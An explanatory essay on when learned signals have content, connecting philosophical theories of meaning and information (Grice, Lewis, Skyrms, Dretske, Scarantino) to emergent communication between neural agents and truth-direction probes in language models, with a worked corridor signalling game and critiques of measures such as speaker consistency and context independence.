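# When a learned signal has content, and how to tell

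## What are we asking when we ask whether a signal has content?

A signal is something that one system produces and another responds to. Alarm calls, traffic lights and the symbols that pass between two computer programs are all signals. The content of a signal is what it represents, and a signal with content can be right or wrong about something. Philosophers have long wanted to know how signals come to have content when nobody has agreed on it. Machine learning provides new cases. In research on emergent communication, artificial agents develop a signalling code during training because it helps them with a task. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) reviews 181 publications on such codes. In interpretability research, people try to work out what the numbers that pass between the layers of a single trained network represent. No designer chose meanings for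 the signals in either case, and the signals may not have any.

### Two signals in doubt

In 2017 Lazaridou and co-workers built a game for two networks, which Lazaridou and Baroni later described in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020). A "sender" network receives two photographs, say of a dog and a car, and a mark showing which is the target. It emits one symbol from a fixed alphabet. A "receiver" network gets the symbol, along with the two photographs in random order, and has to pick the target. Both networks earn a reward when the receiver picks correctly, and with enough practice they do well. In 2018 Bouchacourt and Baroni trained agents on the same photographs, which show about 500 kinds of object, and then tested them on blobs of random visual noise. The agents did nearly as well on the noise. Symbols that stood for kinds of object, such as dogs or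 vehicles, would not have helped them tell two blobs apart. Lazaridou and Baroni suspect that the symbols carry comparisons of shallow visual properties, and note that agents who compared average pixel intensity in patches of the two images might need as few as two symbols.

A direction in the activations of a language model raises the same doubt. Activations are the numbers a network computes between input and output. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers and holds 4,096 of these numbers at each layer for every token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark). Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fed the model true and false statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France" and recorded the activations at the closing full stop. For each layer they trained a probe, a small model that predicts a property from a network's activations.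 The probe multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the statement is true. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and researchers call it a truth direction.

From layer 4 onward the probes sorted these statements almost perfectly. Poulis and colleagues also tried them on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". They scored the probes by the chance that a randomly chosen true statement ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so that 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, which means they almost always ranked the false statement higher. In the middle layers the problem disappeared. This would be expected if the early direction tracked whether the city and the country belong together, which matches truth only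 when the statement isn't negated. Levinstein and Herrmann had already found other truth probes failing on negation, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Marks and Tegmark's explanation that such probes may pick up features that only correlate with truth in the training data. Even success on negations would not show that a probe tracks what the model believes. According to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), truth probes that generalise well may still track how coherent or how likely a statement is.

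### Vehicle and content

We know that one of these signals is a symbol from an alphabet and the other is a pattern across 4,096 numbers, but we don't know what either represents. Philosophers call the item that has the content the vehicle, so in each case we know the vehicle but not the content.

Interpretability researchers often blur this distinction, obvious as it sounds. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's blog post for people in that field, attributes the confusion to the word "feature". In an influential 2020 paper on circuits in neural networks, Olah and colleagues write that weights connect features, which makes features parts of the network. But they also write of a network looking for the eyes and whiskers of a cat, which are things in the world. The post recommends asking separately what a model represents and which part of the model does the representing,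 since the two questions may need different methods. A probe that reads truth off layer 7 with great accuracy is good evidence of where to look, but it may be poor evidence of what is represented there.

It is safer to think of content as a condition that the world may or may not meet. The post instead defines content as the thing outside the model that the vehicle represents. That definition works when the representation is accurate, but a map can also represent a bridge that nobody ever built, and then there is no bridge for the map to be related to.

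### Meaning that can be false

Most later discussion starts from a distinction that the philosopher Paul Grice drew in *Meaning* (1957). He compared the remark that a patient's spots mean measles with the remark that three rings on a bus bell mean the bus is full. If the patient doesn't have measles, the spots did not mean measles. But if the conductor rang by mistake and the bus is half empty, the rings still meant that it was full. Grice called the meaning of the spots natural and the meaning of the rings non-natural. One can also put the meaning of the rings in quotation marks ("the bus is full") and ask what the conductor meant by ringing, but neither makes sense for the spots.

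Natural meaning, in Grice's sense, requires more than correlation. If dark clouds appear and the day stays dry, the clouds did not mean rain. They were weak evidence of rain, but we wouldn't call them false. So a signal can be unreliable without ever being wrong, and a sceptic about learned signals believes they are like this.

Grice explained non-natural meaning by intentions. To mean something by an utterance is, roughly, to intend it to have an effect on an audience, and to intend the effect to come about because the audience recognises that intention. A man who is shown a photograph of his wife being too familiar with someone else will draw his conclusion whether or not he thinks anyone meant him to see it. A sketch of the same scene will convince him only if he takes the artist to be telling him something. Grice counted the sketch as having non-natural meaning and the photograph as having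 none. On this account, the symbols in the photograph game probably lack non-natural meaning, since there is little reason to credit a small sender network with intentions about what a receiver network will recognise. In *Signal meaning*, Franke likewise says that animals presumably fail Grice's condition and that flowers and neurons certainly do.

Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, rejects the choice and asserts that "all meaning is natural meaning". In a note, Skyrms accepts that Grice found a real difference, but describes it as the difference between conventional and non-conventional meaning, and holds that natural processes such as evolution and learning create the conventions. Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, agrees with Skyrms that there is no fundamental split, but thinks we still need to explain how natural meaning, which cannot be false, gives rise to sentences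 that can be.

Birch's own example shows why so many philosophers take the possibility of error as the mark of content. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes, and now and then a vervet gives the leopard call on seeing a cheetah. We would like to say that this call is false, which requires that it represent "leopard" and not "leopard or cheetah". Correlation alone can't settle which of these it represents, because the call goes along with cheetahs in much the same way as it does with leopards. If we are allowed to add the cause of a mistake to the content, we can explain away any mistake, and a signal that fits whatever produces it does not represent the world as being one way rather than another. Error only has to be possible, so a code that has never misfired can have content, provided something would count as a misfire.

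We can reinterpret the apparent errors of learned signals in the same way. The sender network may have mislabeled the blobs of noise as dogs and cars, or it may have correctly signaled something about their pixels. The direction at layer 7 may have misrepresented a negated sentence as false, or it may have correctly represented that Paris and Australia do not go together. We cannot count the errors until we have an independent way to determine the content. Birch notes that no solution has won wide acceptance in three decades and that some philosophers now doubt there is one.

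Grice also argues by example that correlation plus a learned response is not enough for content. People tend to put on a tail coat when they are about to go to a dance, and onlookers tend to conclude from the coat that a dance is coming. Both habits are learned. Yet putting on the coat does not mean that one is going to a dance, in the sense in which the bus bell means something. Grice thinks an intention is missing. Another possible explanation, which requires less of the sender and receiver, is that people do not generally put on the coat because of what onlookers will conclude from it. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, put this sort of dependence at the centre of communication. Senders signal as they do because of how receivers respond, and receivers respond as they do because of how senders signal.

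### The signalling game

The standard model of that mutual dependence comes from David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention*. One of its examples is the lantern code of the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church can see how the British army is coming, but all he can do is hang lanterns in the tower for Paul Revere, who can see only the lanterns but can prepare the defences. One lantern stands for an attack by land and two for an attack by sea, though the opposite code would have worked just as well.

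In general there is a set of states of the world, each with a probability P(s), a set of messages and a set of acts. A sender's rule σ gives the probability of sending message m in state s, and a receiver's rule ρ gives the probability of performing act a on receiving m. A payoff u(s, a) depends only on the state and the act, and in the simplest version sender and receiver get the same payoff. LaCroix (2025), in *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals*, gives a formal definition, on which the expected payoff of a pair of rules is

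π(σ, ρ) = Σₛ P(s) Σₘ σ(m | s) Σₐ ρ(a | m) u(s, a).

Suppose there are two equally likely states, two messages and two acts, with a payoff of 1 when the act fits the state and 0 when it does not. Two pairs of sender and receiver rules get the maximum payoff of 1, and they differ only in which message goes with which state. Lewis called such pairs signalling systems. Each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own rule. Each is also a separating equilibrium, because every state has its own message. In a pooling equilibrium, the sender ignores the state and the receiver ignores the message, which in this example gives an average payoff of 0.5. This is still a Nash equilibrium, because the receiver gains nothing by listening to a sender whose messages do not vary with the state, and the sender gains nothing by sending informative messages to a receiver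 who does not listen. With three or more states there is also partial pooling, where the sender uses one message for two of the states and another message for the rest.

Lewis's players were rational, wanted the same things and knew a good deal about each other. Beginning in 1996, Skyrms replaced these assumptions with evolution or trial-and-error learning. In the evolutionary version, the share p(A) of a population that follows strategy A grows at the rate p(A) × [U(A) − U], where U(A) is the average payoff to A and U is the average payoff across the population. Strategies that do better than average therefore spread, even if no individual understands why.

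Learning works in a similar way. In an urn model, the sender has an urn for each state, containing one ball for each message, and the receiver has an urn for each message, containing one ball for each act. Nature picks a state, the sender draws a ball from the urn for that state and sends the corresponding message, and the receiver draws a ball from the urn for that message and performs the corresponding act. Both players put their balls back, and if the act fits the state, each adds another ball of the same kind. At first, every message is equally likely in every state, but chance early successes make some draws more likely, and later successes reinforce them. Skyrms cites a proof that, in the game with two equally likely states, this process ends in a signalling system with probability one.

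The guarantee depends on how probable each state is. In a later chapter of *Signals*, Skyrms reports that pooling equilibria are unstable when the states are equally likely, so evolution moves away from them, but that there is "bad news" when the probabilities are unequal. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) explain why in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*. When one state is much more common than the other, an agent can do quite well by always performing the act that suits the common state. Agents who listen to signals lose out whenever they meet a partner whose signals carry no information, and populations in evolutionary models often end up pooling.

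### How deep-learning agents learn to signal

Modern research on emergent communication implements Lewis's game with neural networks instead of urns. In the version *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) describes, the sender network takes in an object as a list of numbers and produces a sequence of symbols. The receiver network takes in these symbols and a set of candidate objects, then chooses one of the objects. If it chooses the object the sender received, both networks get a reward, which a training algorithm uses to adjust their weights.

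Symbols are an obstacle to the usual way of training networks, backpropagation, which works backwards from an error at the output and calculates how a small change in each weight would have reduced it. A symbol is an all-or-nothing choice, so the effects of small changes do not pass through it. One remedy is a rule called REINFORCE, which makes rewarded choices more probable and is closely related to adding balls to an urn. The other is to let the sender emit a smooth approximation of a symbol during training. The error can then pass from the receiver back to the sender, so the sender learns from the receiver's inner workings as well as from success and failure. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2025) trains ordinary small networks in this second way. In the run whose code came out as most useful for learning human languages, the objects had 11 attributes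 with six possible values each, the receiver chose among 24 candidates, and each message was 16 symbols long, drawn from a vocabulary of 9,721.

In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), two language-model agents play 200 rounds of a signalling game with eight objects that differ in colour, shape and size. The receiver picks from four candidates, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. After each round, both agents learn the true target, and each keeps a private memory.

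No one tells the agents what a symbol should mean. The 2024 review says that messages "begin to take on meaning" through repeated trials and optimisation. Perhaps they do, but the training rewards only the right choice at the end. The agents that coped with visual noise were trained this way.

### One network as sender and receiver

A message can be a list of continuous numbers, as it is between agents in DIAL, a system Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2016. Lazaridou and Baroni observe that such a message is equivalent to one more layer of activations in a larger network that contains both agents. They see this as a reason to prefer discrete symbols, which keep the agents separate. The equivalence also holds in the other direction, so any layered network can be cut at some layer into a sender and a receiver. The layers before the cut are the sender, the activations at the cut are the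 message, and the layers after the cut are the receiver. The input is the state, the output is the act, and the training objective supplies the payoff. A truth direction is then a candidate signal from the earlier layers to the later ones. The researcher's probe reads the same activations, but the network did not develop alongside it.

Planer and Godfrey-Smith think that the sender-receiver pattern can exist inside a single organism, but they are wary of finding it too easily. In their view, a sender and a receiver are not simply everything upstream and downstream of a supposed representation. Neurons create new patterns of activity as well as passing messages along, and people are eager to see signs wherever they look. Planer and Godfrey-Smith conclude that being a sender-receiver system is a matter of degree. The same worry applies to artificial networks, since one could divide a 32-layer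 model after layer 7 or after layer 20, and nothing in its design singles out either place as the point where a sender stops and a receiver begins.

### The corridor game

A small example with fixed numbers makes it easier to compare the different accounts of content. Two agents, a scout and a mover, have to deal with a corridor that is blocked with probability 0.25 and otherwise clear. The scout has a camera that always reports a block when there is one, but also reports a block in a third of the cases where the corridor is clear.

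The scout can send one of two messages, m1 or m2, and the mover receives the message but has no view of the corridor. The mover can take a detour or go straight on. Both agents get the same payoff:

| | Corridor blocked | Corridor clear |
|---|---|---|
| Mover detours | 6 | 2 |
| Mover goes straight | 0 | 6 |

The scout and the mover learned a code in training. The scout sends m1 when the corridor looks blocked on camera and m2 when it looks clear. The mover detours on m1 and goes straight on m2. The corridor sometimes looks blocked when it is clear, and the scout then sends m1, so the code distinguishes the two camera readings perfectly but not the two states of the corridor. The scout and the mover could also be the earlier and later layers of a single network, with m1 and m2 as two patterns of activation between them. The set-up leaves open whether m1 means that the corridor is blocked,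 that it looks blocked, or that the mover should take the detour.

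## Is it enough that a signal carries information?

On one view, m1 means whatever a receiver could learn from it, so its content depends only on how messages correlate statistically with states of the world. Fred Dretske gave this view its classic form in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) and set a demanding condition that later writers have tried to relax.

### From certainty to changes in probability

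According to Dretske, a signal carries the information that P if the probability of P is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given what the receiver already knows alone. Prior knowledge matters because it determines which possibilities are still open. Scarantino (2015), in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, gives the example of a message that John is neither at the gym nor at the office. We learn that he is at the bar if we already knew he was at one of the three, but much less if we did not.

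By this test, m2 carries the information that the corridor is clear, because it raises the probability of a clear corridor from 0.75 to 1. The message m1 does not carry the information that the corridor is blocked, because the corridor is clear half the time the scout sends it.

Hardly any real signal meets this standard. A ringing doorbell doesn't make it certain that a visitor is at the door. Dretske replied that we may take some conditions for granted, such as that the wires are intact and no demon is pressing the button. Scarantino grants this, but points out that children ringing and running away is an ordinary possibility. Even m2 meets the standard only because the camera never misses a block. If it missed one in a thousand, m2 would no longer carry the information that the corridor is clear. Dretske also offered a stricter definition, on which a law of nature or logic has to guarantee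 the connection. By 1988 he no longer required a law, only some condition that explains why the correlation persists, but the correlation still had to be perfect.

Scarantino's repair starts from a distinction that Rudolf Carnap drew in 1950. When we say that evidence confirms a hypothesis, we may mean that the hypothesis is now probable, or that it is more probable than it was before. Dretske's definition requires both, and sets the first at its maximum. Scarantino separates them. A signal carries incremental information about a state if

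P(state | signal, background data) ≠ P(state | background data),

and the left-hand side is the overall support that the signal gives to the state. Any change in the probability will do, up or down. So m1 carries incremental information about a block, whose probability it raises from 0.25 to 0.5, and also about a clear corridor, whose probability it lowers from 0.75 to 0.5.

Scarantino does not require a reason for the correlation either. If all the coins in a pocket happen to be silver, and our background data include this, then the news that a coin comes from that pocket carries the information that it is silver, even though we could not rely on the correlation to hold tomorrow. Scarantino allows that representation, unlike information, may require such a reason.

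### The content of m1 and m2 in numbers

Skyrms, in *Signals*, turns the change in probability into an account of content. For each state s, take the probability of s given the message m, divide it by the probability of s without the message, and take the logarithm to base 2:

log₂ [P(s | m) / P(s)].

The result is positive if the message raises the probability of the state, negative if it lowers it, and zero if it doesn't change it. For Skyrms, the message's informational content is the vector of these numbers, one for each state.

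To work it out for the corridor game, we need to know how often the scout sends each message. The corridor is blocked in a quarter of all cases, and the scout always sends m1 then. It also sends m1 in a third of the clear cases, or another quarter of all cases. It therefore sends m1 half the time, and the corridor is blocked in half of those cases. It sends m2 the other half of the time, and the corridor is then always clear.

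| | Corridor blocked | Corridor clear |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before any message | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Probability given m1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability given m2 | 0 | 1 |
| Vector of m1 | log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 1 | log₂(0.5 / 0.75) = −0.58 |
| Vector of m2 | log₂(0 / 0.25) = −∞ | log₂(1 / 0.75) = 0.42 |

Zero has no logarithm, but Birch notes that the logarithm tends to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. Minus infinity marks a state that the message rules out.

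The vector describes a single message. Mutual information, the standard measure of how much two things reveal about each other, is an average over all of them. We multiply each entry by the probability that the message and the state occur together, and add up:

0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × (−0.58) + 0.5 × 0.42 ≈ 0.31 bits.

The fourth combination, m2 with a blocked corridor, never occurs and adds nothing to the sum. We can check the sum using entropy, which measures the mover's uncertainty. Entropy is 0.81 bits before any message, zero after m2, and 1 bit after m1, when the two states are equally likely. The average after a message is 0.5 bits, which is 0.31 less than before. Although m1 increases the mover's uncertainty, it still carries information, because a block is twice as likely as usual when m1 is sent.

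Skyrms holds that propositional content, the kind we can put into a that-clause, is a special case of the vector. A message's propositional content is that the actual state is one of those it does not rule out. So m2 has the content that the corridor is clear. But m1, which we might call a warning, rules out neither state and so has no propositional content about the corridor. Dretske's difficulty also returns. If the camera missed one block in a thousand, the first entry for m2 would change from minus infinity to about −9. This would make little difference to the mover, but m2 would lose its propositional content.

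Scarantino objects that the vector, a bare list of numbers, doesn't identify the states whose probabilities have changed, though Skyrms could easily add them. The more important objection is that the vector leaves out how probable each state ends up. A message that raises the probability of a block from 1% to 2% gets the same entry, 1, as a message that raises it from 25% to 50%, and that difference would matter to a receiver. Shea and colleagues record only the final probabilities, (0.5, 0.5) for m1 and (0, 1) for m2, and stipulate that a message has no informational content if it changes no probabilities. Scarantino would report both the change and the final probabilities. Reporting both seems best, since each of the other two proposals discards something a receiver could use.

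### Is the vector a full theory of meaning?

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, wrote in 1948 that the meaning of messages was irrelevant to the engineering problem of transmitting them. Many philosophers concluded that the theory can measure an amount of information but not its content. Isaac (2018), in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, disagrees, citing parallel work by Alan Turing and colleagues at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. Their aim from the start was to find meaning, and they used the same logarithms of probability ratios to judge how strongly an intercepted string favoured one hypothesis over another about the settings of the German Enigma machines.

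Isaac holds that a semantics must assign each signal one formal object that captures everything the signal conveys and can be compared with the world. The vector does this for natural meaning. It also specifies what a receiver may infer and gives degrees of synonymy. Dark clouds and low air pressure, for example, change the probability of rain and of much else in similar ways, so their vectors are close together. Averaging the entries for one message, weighted by the final probabilities, gives the amount of information in that message, which is 0.21 bits for m1 and 0.42 bits for m2. Unlike the vector, this average doesn't show what the information is about.

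A signal's vector differs from the meaning of a sentence. No general rule gives the vector for two events together from their separate vectors, and the vector for the absence of a signal is not the signal's vector with the signs reversed. If we learn that a die came up two, we know it came up even, but if we learn that it didn't come up two, we know only a little more about whether it came up even. The same is true in the corridor game, where not sending m1 amounts to sending m2, and (−∞, 0.42) is not (1, −0.58) with the signs reversed. Isaac thinks it would be chauvinistic to require every theory of meaning to work like logic.

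The empirical support comes from research on words. In 2007 Bullinaria and Levy counted which words occur near which others in a large body of text, turned the counts into vectors in several ways, and tested the vectors on tasks such as the synonym questions from a test of English as a foreign language. Vectors of log probability ratios did best, but only after Bullinaria and Levy replaced the negative entries with zeros. With the negative entries left in, these vectors did worst of all the kinds tested. Isaac blames this on limited data, which make rare combinations look rarer than they are. That may be right, but the results then support only a modified version of the theory. Isaac also accepts that these vectors record what words indicate about other words, not what they mean about the world. The experiments show that correlations can reveal which words are similar in meaning, but not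 that correlations give a word a condition under which it would be true.

### What machine-learning researchers measure

Researchers on emergent communication compute much the same quantities under other names. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) defines positive signalling as statistical dependence between the messages an agent sends and either its observations or its actions. This is close to Scarantino's incremental information, because the dependence exists exactly when some message changes the probability of some observation or action. Lowe and colleagues call the definition very loose and expect most agents that can communicate to meet it to some degree, so the interesting question is how strong the dependence is. Peters and colleagues found that the field has many metrics but still has trouble comparing results.

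One of these metrics is speaker consistency, which Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used to see how close an agent's messages and actions come to a one-to-one match. In the simpler version that Lowe and colleagues give, it is the mutual information between an agent's message m and the same agent's next action a:

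SC = Σₐ Σₘ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))].

*Reinforcement Communication Learning in Different Social Network Structures* (2020) divides this by the average of the message and action entropies, which keeps the score between 0 and 1.

Speaker consistency is high when an agent's messages predict what it is about to do. Synonyms don't lower it, as long as the agent doesn't use the same message for different actions. But an agent may also send messages about what it has seen or done, and these need not be related to its next action. The scout is an extreme case. Its messages reveal the camera reading perfectly, but its speaker consistency is zero because it only sends messages and so has no varying action for them to predict.

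Context independence measures how well messages line up with concepts, such as colours or numbers. It comes from Bogin, Geva and Berant, in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers* (2018). For each concept c in a set C, find the message mᶜ that makes c most probable. Then

CI = (1 / |C|) Σ꜀ p(mᶜ | c) × p(c | mᶜ).

The score is 1 if each concept has its own message and the agent always uses it. With "blocked" and "clear" as the concepts in the corridor game, the best message for "blocked" is m1, which contributes 1 × 0.5, and the best for "clear" is m2, which contributes 2/3 × 1. The score is the average, 0.58. With "looks blocked" and "looks clear" as the concepts, the score is 1. Bogin and colleagues describe a code in one of their tables, with a score of 0.74, as relatively context-independent.

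Unlike speaker consistency, this measure penalises synonyms. Suppose the scout used a third message, m3, for half of the corridors that look clear. The mover could learn just as much as before, but the score for the two camera readings would fall from 1 to 0.75. Codes that rely on context also score badly. A message that works like "the bigger one" picks out different objects on different occasions, so it matches no single kind of object even if the receiver never makes a mistake. *Context-dependent communication under environmental constraints* (2023) makes the general point that such a code will look imperfect to an observer who considers only the signal. To detect context dependence, the paper compares the receiver's actual accuracy with the accuracy the receiver would have if it always picked, from the objects present, the one the signal most often stands for.

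A high context independence score does not show that messages keep their meaning in different surroundings, because nothing in the formula refers to surroundings. A code could score 1 in both a kitchen and a street even if the same message stood for different things in the two places. *Cognitively-Inspired Emergent Communication via Knowledge Graphs for Assisting the Visually Impaired* (2025) therefore goes beyond what the formula supports when it takes a high score to show that messages are "semantically stable" and that blind users can interpret them consistently in different surroundings.

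Some researchers instead report the entropy of the messages an agent sends for a given input. Low entropy means that the agent consistently responds to that input with the same message. But Lowe and colleagues point out that entropy is also low for an agent that sends the same message whatever it observes. If the scout always sent m1, the entropy for each camera reading would be zero, as it is now, but the messages would carry no information.

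### Too many contents

In the corridor game, the vector seems to give each message one definite content only because we have already decided which events are signals, which states they are about and where the probabilities come from.

Suppose that the scout's processor runs warmer whenever the camera shows a block. The warmth then has the same vector as m1, though the mover can't feel it and the scout doesn't produce it for anyone. We could even treat the corridor as a sign of the message, because a block raises the probability of m1 from 0.5 to 1, which again gives an entry of 1. Isaac accepts that every event in a correlated set has content, and calls this "a feature, not a bug". On this view, the world is full of information, and we begin to sort events into signs and things signified only when some organism uses the first to respond to the second. This position is consistent, but it means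 that information alone doesn't distinguish m1 from a warm processor.

The choice of states matters just as much. If the states are the two camera readings, m1 has the vector (1, −∞), and the messages and states share 1 bit of information instead of 0.31. We could also combine the camera and the corridor to get three states: blocked, clear but looking blocked, and clear and looking clear. The vector of m1 is then (1, 1, −∞), and its propositional content is that the corridor is blocked or merely looks blocked. So the same message in the same game can have no propositional content or either of two different contents, depending on how we divide up the possibilities. Birch acknowledges that picking out the relevant states can be hard outside simple models.

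We also need a population of cases to supply the probabilities. If we moved the scout and the mover to a building where the corridor is blocked three quarters of the time, the vector of m1 would change from (1, −0.58) to (0.26, −1.32), though neither agent had changed. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Ruth Millikan's example is a bacterium that swims along the earth's magnetic field to reach water with less oxygen. The pull of its internal magnets is a good guide to where that water is in the northern hemisphere but a much worse one across all the oceans, and we could also count cases only within some oddly shaped patch of sea. Millikan proposes using the cases that the animal or its species has sampled.

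Scarantino welcomes this as a special case of relativity to background data and denies that it makes information subjective. A car's speed is relative to an observer, but once we have chosen the observer, there is a fact about the speed. It would be odd to object to the notion of speed, or of information, because of this relativity.

For a trained network, the population is usually the researcher's dataset. If the dataset contains no negated statements, the early truth direction that Poulis and colleagues found is the same vector for both "this is true" and "this city and this country belong together".

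Finally, the vector stays the same whatever the receiver does. Suppose the mover reversed what it learned, going straight on m1 and detouring on m2. The average payoff would fall from 5 to 2.5, but m1 would still have the vector (1, −0.58), and the messages and the corridor would still share 0.31 bits. Skyrms also allows signals to carry information about the receiver's acts, but only that information would change. The machine-learning measures have the same limitation. Lowe and colleagues trained agents whose messages scored well on these measures even though the other agent ignored nearly all the messages. Calcott, Pocheville and Griffiths (2020), in *Signals that make a difference*, see a tension between how Skyrms talks about signalling networks and the formal measure of information he applies to them.

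Informational content does not depend on the receiver, and Shea and colleagues do not regard this as a defect. The concept was only meant to describe how signals go together with states, and they keep it alongside a second one that takes account of success. It is the right concept for many purposes. Someone who monitors two agents by reading their messages needs to know what can be learned from the messages, whether or not the agents use them well. A probe likewise gives evidence of what can be learned from a signal. But we began by asking for content that would let a signal be right or wrong, and Birch has proved that the propositional content Skyrms reads off the vector can never be false.

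### How content settles out of a practice

Skyrms later proposed a different route from information to propositional content. In *Propositional content in signals*, he and Barrett (2019) argue that content emerges once signalling that transfers information has settled into a pattern. In the simplest case, sender and receiver want the same thing and reach an equilibrium in which each state has its own signal. We can then identify each signal's content from the equilibrium. For example, if a caller says "rain" when and only when it is raining, and the listener takes an umbrella, "rain" means that it is raining.

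Many settled practices involve deception. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. The flash raises the probability of both a willing mate and a hungry predator. If its content included every possibility it leaves open, it would mean "a mate or a predator", and no firefly would ever deceive another. Skyrms and Barrett think this view of content loses a useful distinction, and that we would never accept it for human conversation.

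Their solution is to separate contexts in which sender and receiver have a common interest from those in which they do not. A signal's content is the information it carries at equilibrium in the common-interest contexts, and it keeps that content when someone uses it elsewhere. For example, "wolf" does not get its meaning from the false cries of the boy who cried wolf, even if such cries become more common than they are in the story. Without a settled practice in common-interest contexts, a signal has no content on this account.

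A simulation shows how a signal could come to be used both to warn and to deceive. First, a sender and a receiver in an urn model learn to use one signal for "predator" and another for "no predator". The receiver is rewarded for fleeing when there is a predator and staying when there is none. Then the sender also gets chances to profit from a false alarm, as capuchin monkeys do when they give alarm calls to scare others away from food. These chances arise in a quarter of all rounds, always when there is no predator. After a million further rounds, the sender deceived the receiver successfully in about 90% of the rounds that offered such a chance, and rarely lied in the others. The receiver still fled when it received the "predator" signal. When chances to lie were much more common, the lies eventually undermined the signals.

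A predator is present half the time. Before the sender learns to lie, the alarm has the vector (1, −∞) for "predator" and "no predator". Once the sender lies at every opportunity, it gives the alarm in three quarters of all rounds, and a predator is present in two thirds of these, so the vector changes to (0.42, −0.58). By the rule in *Signals*, the alarm no longer has any propositional content. For Skyrms and Barrett, it still means that there is a predator, because that is what it indicates in the contexts of common interest. In the other contexts, they count it as false.

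This is an improvement, but it relies on more than information, because we also have to know what the sender and the receiver stand to gain and whether their practice has settled. The scout and the mover always share the same payoff, so every round of the corridor game is a context of common interest. We still have to choose what counts as a state. Skyrms and Barrett take the state to be what the sender observes, here the camera reading. m1 then means that the corridor looks blocked, and the scout makes no mistake when it sends m1 about a clear corridor. If the state is instead the actual condition of the corridor, m1 still rules out nothing. Neither choice makes m1 a warning that the corridor is blocked. To get that reading, we would have to look at how the mover responds to the message and when that response pays off.

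## Does the receiver have to act on the signal?

Lowe and colleagues worked out why their agents sent informative messages that had almost no effect on the other agent.

### Informative messages that had no effect

Their agents played one-shot matrix games in pairs. In each round, both agents saw two payoff tables, which gave each agent's reward for every combination of actions. One agent, chosen at random, sent a message. The other read it and replied, and then both acted at the same time. The tables were 2×2, 4×4 or 8×8, and the agents had 4, 6 or 10 messages to choose from. Sending a message did not directly affect either agent's reward, and the agents' interests only partly overlapped. The agents learned by REINFORCE, a rule that makes rewarded choices more probable.

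When the payoffs stayed the same during training, the agents did not learn to communicate. If they had some interests in common, each settled on a single action and adapted to what the other did. Lowe and colleagues then drew new payoffs for every round from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3. This made each agent harder to predict, so messages about its plans should have been more useful. The messages became informative. In the 2×2 games, speaker consistency (the mutual information between an agent's messages and its own next action) rose to about 0.2, compared with 0.001 for random messages and a maximum of 0.69. Plots of the agents' actions in different games showed one agent clearly signalling its next move.

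In another run of the experiment, Lowe and colleagues scrambled the messages. They replaced each one with a random message before either agent saw it, so nothing an agent sent could affect the other. They also tried leaving the message part of the network untrained, and using separate networks for acting and messaging. Speaker consistency came out as follows:

| | 2×2 games | 4×4 games | 8×8 games |
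|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message part untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Scrambling made no clear difference to speaker consistency or average reward. In the 2×2 games, the average reward was 1.43 without scrambling and 1.42 with it. The messages must therefore have become informative for some reason other than their usefulness to the other agent.

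The network's design caused this effect. Each agent had one output layer for actions and another for messages, and both took their input from the same hidden layer. To act well, the network had to arrange its hidden activations so that a flat boundary could separate games that called for different actions. The message layer also draws flat boundaries through these activations, so even with random weights it will tend to produce different messages on the two sides. The messages were therefore a by-product of learning to act, like the warmth of the scout's processor in the corridor game. When the message layer had a network of its own, most of the effect disappeared, though about a quarter of it remained in the 4×4 games.

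The agents made no use of the information in their opponent's messages. To find out why, Lowe and colleagues trained probes to predict the opponent's action with and without the opponent's message. The probes were almost as accurate without the message. Both agents could see both payoff tables, which already contained most of the information in the message.

The result also held for agents that remembered the last five rounds and learned with a different algorithm. Lowe and colleagues suspect it could occur wherever actions and messages depend on shared features, which is a common design, but they do not claim that it happens often.

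### How to measure listening

Lowe and colleagues call it positive listening when messages influence an agent's behaviour. By their formal definition, an agent with policy π and observation o listens positively if there is some message m from another agent such that

‖π(o, **0**) − π(o, m)‖ > 0.

Here **0** is a vector of zeros that replaces the message, and the double bars stand for a distance between the agent's expected courses of action.

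The comparison with zeros is a weakness. A mover that went straight on when it received zeros but detoured on both m1 and m2 would count as listening, even though it would not matter which message the scout sent. Lowe and colleagues themselves warn against testing for useful communication by blanking the channel after training. Neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs, so they may fail when the messages disappear even if the messages contained nothing useful. Comparing the effects of two real messages is safer.

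Another test is to train the agents from scratch with and without a channel. If they earn more with it, they must be using it. But agents without a channel may earn just as much by settling on a convention, so agents with a channel may be communicating even if they earn no more. We can also look at the weights through which messages enter the receiver's network. The receiver can't be listening if these are all zero, but we learn little if they aren't, because in the matrix games they were about as large as the weights on the payoffs.

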